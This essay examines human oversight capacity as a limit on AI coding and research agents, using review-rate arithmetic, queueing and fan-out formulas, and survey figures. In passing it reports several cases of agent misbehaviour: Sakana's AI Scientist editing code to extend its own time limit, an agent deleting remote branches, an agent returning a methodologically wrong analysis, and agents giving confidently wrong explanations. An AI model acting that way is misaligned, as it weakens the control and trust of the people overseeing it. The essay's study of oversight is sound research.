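# Human oversight capacity as a limit on what AI systems do in the world

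## What human oversight capacity is

Human oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that the available people can review in a given time at a stated level of accuracy. A software developer can use up all of this capacity in an ordinary day of working with a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on request. Each time the agent proposes to edit a file, install a package or run a test, the developer has to accept or refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked roughly like this by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

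Suppose a developer has to approve or reject 400 commands from a coding agent in one day. At a minute each, reading them would take six hours and forty minutes of an eight-hour day, leaving little time for other work. Most of the commands are harmless, but occasionally one isn't, and it appears on the screen as one more line of text among the 400. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

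An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loop: the system plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A language model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results. Approval prompts are part of the harness, so one person can answer 400 prompts while another, running the same model, answers none. For a similar reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) takes as its unit the whole configuration of model, harness, the environment where the actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the authority.

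*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. A person can do this before, during or after an action, with quite different amounts of effort. The paper also points out that the overseer of an agent is very often its user, who has to judge the agent's steps while trying to finish a job with it. The user's capacity for oversight is then whatever attention the job leaves over.

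That attention sets the pace of a piece of work only when it is the binding limit, meaning the only constraint whose loosening would raise output or effect. If 400 prompts are waiting for one reader, the reader is the binding limit, and a model that writes code twice as fast only makes the queue longer.

### How many items, and how many of the bad ones

Human oversight capacity consists of the number of items a person can review and the detection rate, which is the share of bad items the person catches. Published figures tend to give only the number of items. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a press report that an in-house system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, all subject to human review. The paper also notes that this figure doesn't show how thorough the reviews were or whether they changed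 any verdicts.

The arithmetic of the count is simple. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes V for the number of items that need review in a period, L for the reviewer time one item takes at the required depth, and C for the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

The developer in the earlier example receives 400 prompts a day (V), and each takes one minute to review (L). If the developer has two hours a day for them (C = 120 minutes), that covers C/(V × L), or 30%, of the time required. The developer can either leave 280 prompts unread or spend 18 seconds on each of the 400. Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, but it is close to a truism for one person with a fixed amount of time.

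The detection rate takes an experiment to find out. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. If a share p of the V items is bad and reviewers catch a share d, then V × p × (1 − d) bad items get through. With 400 prompts, one in a hundred of them dangerous, and the testers' detection rate, that comes to about three and a half a day. The testers were not working on code of their own, and a developer with real files to lose may well look harder. Still, the result says more than the other figure Anthropic gives, which is that users approve 97% of prompts. A 97% approval rate would be perfectly correct if 97% of the prompts were harmless. (Likewise, a reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad item and let no work through, so a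 detection rate is only worth having if the false alarms stay tolerable.)

As a person reviews more actions, the share of bad ones they catch tends to fall. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion, then search less and grant more, and that the patents they grant are less valid on average. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two safety filters for the same agent, one that sends five actions a day to a person and one that sends five hundred. Turan argues that the second can be more dangerous, though most people would call it safer, because routine requests use up the attention a reviewer needs to catch the rare bad one. His result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, so it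 shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

A claim such as "our team can review 400 changes a day" is incomplete unless it includes a detection rate, because the same team might manage 400 at one detection rate and 60 at another.

### Work that waits and work that nobody starts

The clearest effect of limited oversight capacity is delay. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a review pauses the action, shows a person the context, and lets the work resume only after recording the person's decision. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office where the same people check AI drafts and process everything else, so each extra minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it. As the queue grows, the reviewers in the model become more selective about which drafts they check.

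The other effect is that some work never begins, because the people who would have assigned it know that nobody could check it. This effect is harder to see because it leaves no queue to count. A developer who expects a prompt every few minutes does not give the agent a job that runs all night. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this problem with the old default, under which users could not start a large task and walk away.

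Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification limits the growth of the economy as a whole. They see this limit in the AI products that caught on first, since a person can check chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds. The pattern is suggestive, but those are also the things that early models did best. A survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems is open to the same doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of the systems in the survey run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. The builders may have kept the runs short because nobody could follow longer ones, or because the models lost track of the task after ten steps.

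In either case, capacity limits effects only while somebody actually holds the work back. Catalini and colleagues expect that when work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, competition will push much of it out unverified. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this can happen with every procedure still in place. Once decisions arrive much faster than a person can understand them, the person keeps approving them, relies on signals such as passing automated tests, and leaves the same log entry as a reviewer who read every line. The paper's argument is conceptual and presents no data, though the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands closely resemble the reviewer it describes. Once approval no longer depends on understanding, the work moves as fast as the agents can produce it, even though attention is still scarce.

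### Useful and harmful work

Limited oversight capacity delays work whether or not it benefits anyone. A repair to a hospital's booking system waits in the developer's queue just as long as a destructive command does.

People who misuse AI also have a backlog of its output to check. Someone who sets an agent to break into company networks has to supervise it, because it has the same faults as it would in honest work. Reid and colleagues list made-up answers, a tendency to lose track of long tasks, and confidence that doesn't match the facts. If the agent reports that it has found a working password, someone has to test it. If it gets stuck, someone has to notice and redirect it. A criminal with ten agents has to do this for all ten. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* foresees harmful uses that include influence operations "at a scale no human team could match". Organisers could run an operation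 that large only if they stopped checking most of what it sends out.

Criminals may be able to manage with less oversight. A swindler can tolerate a high error rate because a failed fraudulent message does little harm to the scheme, whereas a bank can't release software that fails as often. Much of what careful developers check for is damage to other people's systems and data, which criminals can ignore. An hour of human attention can therefore cover more harmful work than useful work. The difference is large for mass mailings, which need very little supervision, and smaller for intrusions that fail at the first wrong move, which need a lot.

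### Telling review apart from other limits

Many things other than review can limit what AI does. Anthropic names computing power, chip production, energy and research judgement, meaning the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. Some processes take time, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use. In general, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law.

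A simple question separates review from the rest: if reviewers were added and nothing else changed, would more get done?

Review is the binding limit when adding competent reviewers would get more work done. If a software team has finished changes waiting in a queue, two more reviewers would let it merge more of them by Friday. But if a laboratory's agents have designed a thousand experiments, and it has bench space for twenty and cell cultures that need three weeks to grow, extra reviewers would only approve more designs that the laboratory can't yet run. Extra reviewers also wouldn't help a company that has run out of money for computing time, because there would be no new work to review. If the model can't do the task at all, they would only reject its failures more quickly.

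"Nothing else changed" has to include accuracy, because a manager can raise output by telling reviewers to click faster, but that lowers the detection rate and leaves capacity where it was. The new people must also be able to judge the work, and they need time and access to the code or data itself, which Romanchuk and Bondar count as part of capacity alongside attention. The shortage can also be of people other than reviewers. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding security holes in important software, a model found more than ten thousand serious ones, and Anthropic says that the bottleneck then moved to patching. More reviewers would help to confirm the reports and check the fixes, but someone would still have to install the fixes.

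Model ability is the limit most easily mistaken for review capacity, because a less dependable model needs more review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY, in which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. If reviewer time is the limit, the second system can take on about a third more work with the same staff. A better model can therefore loosen the limit without more reviewers, even though review is still the current limit by the add-reviewers test.

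The closest thing to a trial of the test for the developer with 400 prompts came when Anthropic replaced the human approver with an automated check. Anthropic says that business customers who use this "auto mode" ship about 25% more pull requests, which suggests the prompts had been holding some work back. But the figure comes from the vendor, and people who turn on such a mode may already be heavier users. A colleague may also still have to read each extra pull request, so some of the work may have moved from the approval queue to the review queue.

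### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Zhu and Cai warn that it is not the length of time people can safely leave an agent alone.

While horizons were a few minutes long, a person could read all the output before asking for more. Longer tasks produced more output per request, and output grew very quickly at the companies that build the models. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they measure only quantity, in lines of code. But the same document also reports, less flatteringly, that human code review has become a new bottleneck inside the company.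 Boris Cherny of Anthropic gave the same account to Fortune (2026) in June, saying that writing code was the bottleneck until the agent took it over, and then reviewing it was. Two months later, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and the developer with 400 prompts no longer had to answer most of them.

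## Forms of human review and what they cost

With the approval prompts gone, the developer still has several ways to review an agent's work. They choose what to ask for and which folders the agent may open. They can read a plan before the agent starts, watch it work, or read only the finished code, and somebody else may go through the logs a month later. Only some of these forms of review delay the work, and each misses mistakes that another would catch. The table lists them in the order they happen.

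| Form | What the reviewer sees | What it tends to miss | How long the work waits | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task and permissions | The request and the agent's settings | Failures nobody foresaw | Until the setup is ready | Detail of the instructions |
| Approving a plan | A description of the intended steps | Departures from the plan | One pause | Length and number of drafts |
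| Approving each action | One command or file change | Harm that builds up over many steps | A pause at every prompt | Number of prompts |
| Live monitoring | A running log or screen | Errors that look normal | No wait unless someone interrupts | Running time of the agent |
| Review of the finished product | Code, a document or a result | A wrong method with a plausible result | Until a reviewer is free | Size and number of revisions |
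| Audit after the fact | Logs and other records | Whatever falls outside the sample | No wait | Number and length of records |
| Review by an institution | A written proposal or manuscript | Whatever the document leaves out | Often until the next meeting | Members' hours |

### Setting the task and the permissions

Review starts before the agent acts. A person writes the request, supplies background, and decides which directories and outside services the agent may access and how much computing time it may use. Passi and Singh call this steering in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society.

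People put very different amounts of work into it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also worked. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. A third worked with an agent that a different team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran on. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 53% reported restricting what their agents could access. (The sample came from social media and a paid survey platform, so it doesn't represent developers in general, and the answers are the developers' own accounts of their habits.)

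A permission takes very little human effort per action, because one setting applies to everything the agent does afterwards, at any hour. But it only covers dangers that someone thought of, and it only works if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

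It is also hard to know how much to specify. Passi and Singh observed this problem in a computational biology laboratory, where a team of biologists and computer scientists tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team writes a task, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot, and gives it to agents including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex under fixed conditions. It examines the outputs, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. The published fieldwork closely describes a few cases from this one team, so it can show how a mistake gets past an expert but not how often that happens.

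The team argued about how long its prompts should be. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, so the agent had to work out the method itself and could get it wrong. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. This meant the scientists had already done much of the thinking, and the supervisor, Rachel, worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run because it used more tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for). The lead researcher, Ryo, had expected the reverse.

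In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

### Approving a plan

Many agents can write out a plan and wait for a person's decision before starting. The person reads a page or so, and no work is wasted if they reject the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used this stage to split large tasks into smaller ones and to question the agent about its design. One developer wrote the central code himself and gave it to the agent after its plan repeatedly failed to match what he wanted.

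Users take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users, who approve nearly every permission prompt, reject 39% of plans. The gap probably overstates the difference in care, since a plan contains more to disagree with and a user may reject a sound one after thinking of something better. Still, plans let people review the choices they have opinions about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

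Most of those execution decisions never appear in the plan, and the agent may not follow the plan. One of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later. Yet when reviewing the result, several of the interviewees treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, which meant they were reviewing the plan again instead of the work.

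### Approving each action

Prior approval requires a person to agree before the system takes an action. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes two common ways to trigger it. The software can stop the agent at fixed points, for instance before every terminal command, or the model can follow instructions about when to request approval. Fixed stops are predictable but frequent. Letting the model decide when to stop interrupts people less often, but it relies on the model to identify which actions matter.

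The reviewer sees a single command, usually while doing something else. This is enough to catch an obviously destructive command, like the deletion of remote branches described earlier. This review is also one of the few chances to catch effects that don't appear in the finished code, since an agent can read a file of passwords or wipe a database and still submit a tidy pull request.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily look closely at the actions they approve. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about both habits. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and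 they reported no more safeguards than anyone else. A manager can therefore infer very little from a team's strict code review about how it handles approval prompts.

An approval prompt that takes ten seconds to answer can delay an agent for an hour if the developer is at lunch, or overnight if it appears just after they leave. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and a typical session had four instructions. Requiring approval for every action would mean roughly 40 approvals in a typical session.

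Many users were avoiding permission prompts well before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Watching the agent work

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. The agent doesn't have to wait, but properly monitoring a two-hour task takes two hours of the person's attention.

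Developers often don't watch an agent closely while it works. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely did, and instead glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking strangely long. Practice may have changed since then, but it seems at least as likely that what the survey respondents called watching included a good deal of glancing. Dhanorkar and colleagues also suggest that their interviewees had less need to watch because they had split the work into pieces small enough to check afterwards.

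People mostly intervene to correct the agent's work. In the survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Redirecting the agent doesn't always work. One interviewee found that it failed to get the agent back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again, losing more work the later he noticed the problem.

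Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows what an expert watcher looks for. In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (on the ground) or swing (in the air). Ryo showed them a plot he uses as a check. It traces the tips of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong before the labelling began.

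But some errors leave the plot looking fine. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If an agent moves data from one to the other without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame of video. The code runs without errors and the two traces still alternate, but the labels describe the wrong moments. Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

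### Reviewing the finished product

When most people think of review, they picture someone reading the code, running it, or checking the answer after the agent finishes. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees talked about this form more than any other. The work usually can't be used until the review is over, so it waits until a reviewer is free and has read it.

How long it takes to read code depends on who wrote it. One interviewee compared agent-written code to another person's handwriting, which takes longer to read than your own. Another spent quite a while working through unfamiliar code to make a change about as small as adjusting a font size. When an agent fixes a fault the reviewer found, the fix may alter something elsewhere. Careful reviewers therefore reread the whole change after each fix, so a review that takes 40 minutes per round takes two hours if it needs three rounds.

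There are few good measurements of the total time people spend on review. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers using Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Agents produce much more at once. Anthropic's session study found an average output of 2,400 words a turn, or nearly 10,000 words over four turns. Reading that much takes 40 minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and code is slower to read than prose. Users whom Anthropic rated as experts received about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the output also have the most to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

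Developers adjust by reading most carefully where a mistake would do harm. One interviewee reads and approves every line when the code belongs to a larger system, because colleagues will make decisions that rely on him knowing how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that he will throw away. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said that agents had reduced their workload, but 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding. Both can be true if the work that remains is the harder part.

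### Auditing after the fact

In an audit after the fact, a person examines all or a sample of what the system has already done. Product review looks only at the result, while an audit also looks at the steps the system took to reach it, which mattered in the laboratory.

One task used video of fruit flies under a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the data for each fly and then average across the group. The agent returned a tidy file with values inside the allowed range, and the team counted the run as a success until they went back through the steps and found that the agent had used one fly in place of all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Ryo called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong." With a different fly,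 the answer could have been wrong too, and anyone who checked only this output would have trusted the agent with the next run.

Finding this sort of error means reading records that were not written for human readers. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor substitute for records because they can be incomplete or wrong. One developer in the interview study estimated that about 10% of the explanations were wrong, and said that these sounded as confident as the rest.

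Auditors therefore read only a sample of logs, which often misses rare faults. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs, ten of which went badly wrong. At half an hour per log, an auditor who reads 20 logs chosen at random spends ten hours and has about an 82% chance of missing every bad run. Reading 200 logs would lower that chance to about 11% but take 100 hours.

An audit appeals to people who want to work quickly because it doesn't delay the agent. It can't prevent the harm it finds, but people can use its findings to change the permissions for the next run. Few developers seem to log or audit what their agents do; only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they did.

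### Review by an institution

Some reviewing bodies have the authority to refuse approval. A research ethics committee reads a study's protocol before anyone recruits a participant, and a biosafety committee reviews experiments with hazardous organisms before they begin. A journal sends finished manuscripts to referees. Unlike the user of an agent, these reviewers don't need to approve the work to meet a deadline, and they can ask whether it should happen at all.

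Ethics committees review a document. This works well for risks that a protocol describes, such as how a study will store people's email addresses, but badly for everything that happens later. An ethics committee approved Wu and colleagues' survey, for example, but no committee could have foreseen that the researchers would have to discard 380 of the 583 submissions as rushed, duplicated or otherwise unusable. Journal referees come in after the work is done and read a cleaned-up account of it. Passi and Singh point out that a phrase like "removed outliers" can hide consequential judgements. If the fly analysis had gone into a paper, the methods section would probably have contained an ordinary sentence about averaging across flies, and a referee would have had no reason to question it.

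Reviewing each item takes a modest number of hours, but the wait can be long. Suppose a committee of ten meets once a month for three hours and decides 15 proposals, and each member spends half an hour reading each one beforehand. Each proposal then takes seven hours of members' time, two in the meeting and five in preparation. A proposal that arrives the day after the deadline waits an extra month. If agents helped a university's researchers draft 100 sound protocols in a week, the committee would need almost seven months to review them all, however quickly the experiments could run.

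Much of this work also goes unpaid. Journals seldom pay referees, so the cost falls on whoever employs them, and committee members often serve on top of a full job. Passi and Singh object to the same arrangement in organisations that adopt agents, where oversight tends to be added informally to someone's existing workload. They want employers to give it dedicated time, training and staff.

### How users move between the forms

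Few companies can see which of these forms people use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two sets of the company's records. One was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on its models. The other came from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

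In Claude's assessment, 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Being in the loop could mean anything from approving a command to having written a message earlier in the conversation. When the researchers checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But the records don't show what customers do later, so a person reading the agent's work the next morning would not count as human involvement.

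The 0.8% matters more for oversight capacity. If that share held for the developer with 400 prompts a day, about three would concern something that nobody could undo, and the other 397 could in principle wait for a later check. This would work only if someone could pick out the three beforehand and people noticed reversible mistakes in time to reverse them. Anthropic could also only look at the calls one by one, so it could not see the combined effect of a series of calls.

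Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give their agents more freedom.

The Claude Code records support the second explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets every action run without a permission prompt, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

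These two trends are consistent with each other. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent at the next prompt, so they have little need to interrupt it. Once they switch the prompts off, they can stop the agent partway through only by interrupting it. A user who changes from one method to the other will therefore raise both figures, even if their total attention stays the same or falls.

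Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of some active monitoring. That may be right, but the company also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also probably differ from those who gave up after 20. Not every interruption is a form of review. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Even experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns, and there is no way to tell from the records whether anyone was watching those turns.

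The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to watch. Among the longest turns, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat as new users arrived. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product were changing along with the models. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

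Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These stops take little human attention because the person only has to look when there is a question. They don't help when the model is confidently wrong, because then it doesn't ask.

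Anthropic's June session study, a follow-up to this work, measured who makes the decisions and how much work each user prompt sets off, but did not update the approval and interruption rates. Those rates date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default, which pushed new users towards answering approval requests. The August change of default moved new users much closer to how experienced users had already chosen to work.

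## Calculating when human review sets the pace

Turning off approval prompts speeds up an agent, but someone usually still has to read its output. How much faster the whole job gets depends on how long that reading takes compared with the rest of the work. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gain can be and when the reviewer sets the pace.

### Speeding up one task

Suppose a developer needs five hours to write a piece of code and one hour to review it. If an agent writes the code ten times faster, in half an hour, the task takes an hour and a half instead of six hours, a fourfold gain. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the review would still take an hour, so the gain could never be more than sixfold.

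Amdahl's law gives the general result:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole task. In the example, p is 5/6 and s is 10, so S is 4. As s grows, S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 6.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after the other, that the task stays the same size, and that review takes as long as it did before. The last assumption is doubtful, since some developers find an agent's code slower to read than their own. If reviewing the invented task takes two hours instead of one, the speedup falls from fourfold to 2.4-fold, and even instant writing would raise it only to threefold. If review takes five and a half hours, the agent saves no time.

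Speeding up either step of a single task still helps, so review isn't a binding limit in the strict sense. But once the agent writes the code in half an hour, halving the review time raises the gain from 4 to 6, while doubling the agent's speed again raises it only to 4.8.

Review becomes the binding limit when the steps overlap, with the agent writing the next change while the developer reads the last one. The developer would then finish one change an hour, six times the original rate, and the agent would be idle half the time. A faster agent would be idle for longer, but the developer would still finish one change an hour.

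Catalini and colleagues argue that even if AI automated 99% of execution, the 1% of essential human oversight would hold back explosive growth. If that 1% is a share of the original working time, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at a hundredfold, and an economy could change beyond recognition before reaching that cap.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Amdahl's law describes one task with a reviewer ready and waiting. In most teams the changes arrive at irregular times and have to wait behind each other. For the simplest kind of queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

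W = 1 / (m − a)

where m is the number of items the reviewer can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive in an hour. The formula assumes one reviewer, who takes items in order and never stops for lunch. Items arrive at random, most reviews are short but a few are long, and the queue has been running long enough to settle down. It also requires a to be smaller than m.

The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who handles an average of four items an hour. The last column adds a second reviewer who works at the same speed from the same queue.

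| Items arriving per hour | Load on a single reviewer | Average time with one reviewer | Average time with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| 3.96 | 99% | 25 hours | 20 minutes |

At 90% load, the reviewer is free for six minutes in every hour, yet a 15-minute review takes two and a half hours to come back. This happens because items arrive in clumps, and the reviewer can't use free time on Monday to read a change that somebody submits on Tuesday.

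A reviewer at 99% load still meets Naito's condition, V × L ≤ C, but with a 25-hour delay. Close to full load, small changes have large effects. If arrivals rise from 3.6 an hour to 3.8, an increase of about 6%, the average delay doubles to five hours. A manager who sees a reviewer idle for a tenth of the day may not expect a little more work to add so much delay.

When items arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the formula gives a negative number and no longer means anything. The queue just keeps growing, by a − m items an hour. With six arrivals an hour and four reviews, the backlog is 16 items at the end of an eight-hour day. After five days it is 80 items, or 20 hours of reading. (If the two rates are exactly equal, the average wait never settles down either.)

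In practice, people may submit less as the queue grows, or the reviewer may spend six minutes on each item instead of 15. The reviewer can then finish ten items an hour, and the average time per item, including the wait, falls to a quarter of an hour. The queue gets shorter, but the reviewer probably misses more.

Agents can also break the assumption that changes arrive at random. Suppose ten changes from an overnight run are waiting at nine in the morning, and each takes exactly 15 minutes to review. The load is low, since reviewing them all takes less than a third of the reviewer's eight-hour day. But the last review isn't done until 11:30, and the average wait for a verdict is over 80 minutes. Starting the agents at different times would shorten the wait more than making any of them faster.

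### Supervising several agents

Fan-out is the number of agents or machines one person can supervise at once. Robotics researchers worked on it about two decades ago, when a robot that could drive itself for a few minutes left its operator with time to spare. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

FO = NT/IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. If three fit, the person can look after three other robots before returning to the first, so they can manage four in total.

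Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes before it needs help, and the help takes five minutes. The fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents. A sixth would have to wait for help, doing nothing useful or making further mistakes.

This is an upper bound, and it assumes that the robots are identical and don't depend on each other. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the person to deal with all the others, so one demanding robot can make a team unmanageable. For example, a person could easily manage three hypothetical agents that each run for an hour and then need ten minutes of attention, since the formula would allow seven. But a fourth agent that needs attention every 15 minutes would go 30 minutes without it whenever the person deals with the other three in a row.

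Real fan-out is lower than the formula predicts for several reasons. An operator who returns to a robot first has to work out what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling while they do. If this takes five minutes in the invented example, the interaction time doubles to ten minutes and the fan-out drops from five to three. Olsen and Goodrich add that people have to remember the state of every robot, so each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. People who distrust a robot also step in sooner than they need to.

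Much of that effort is invisible, because an operator staring at a screen may be thinking about the robot or daydreaming. Researchers have therefore measured attention indirectly, for example by having people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot and counting the sums they completed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, then rearrange the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

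Neglect time is also easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a person can neglect it for longer, even though it gets less done. A robot that accepts detailed logical instructions might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than it saves. Similarly, someone might spend an hour writing a prompt that saves 40 minutes of coding.

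The largest difficulty with AI agents is that a person may not notice when performance drops. Olsen and Goodrich's robots can look effective while driving quickly into a dead end. A coding agent can likewise keep completing tasks on its list while building on a mistake it made in the first one. Its user may think the neglect time is two hours when the work went wrong after ten minutes.

The formula also includes only the attention needed to keep the machines working, so anyone who wants to check the output has to add the time for review. If the hypothetical agent produces a change every 20 minutes and each change takes 20 minutes to review properly, the fan-out is two. If a better model works for 40 minutes at a time but produces twice as much to review, the fan-out is still two. Longer independent runs raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time.

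Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet count includes vehicles that were not on the road. Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including idle time.

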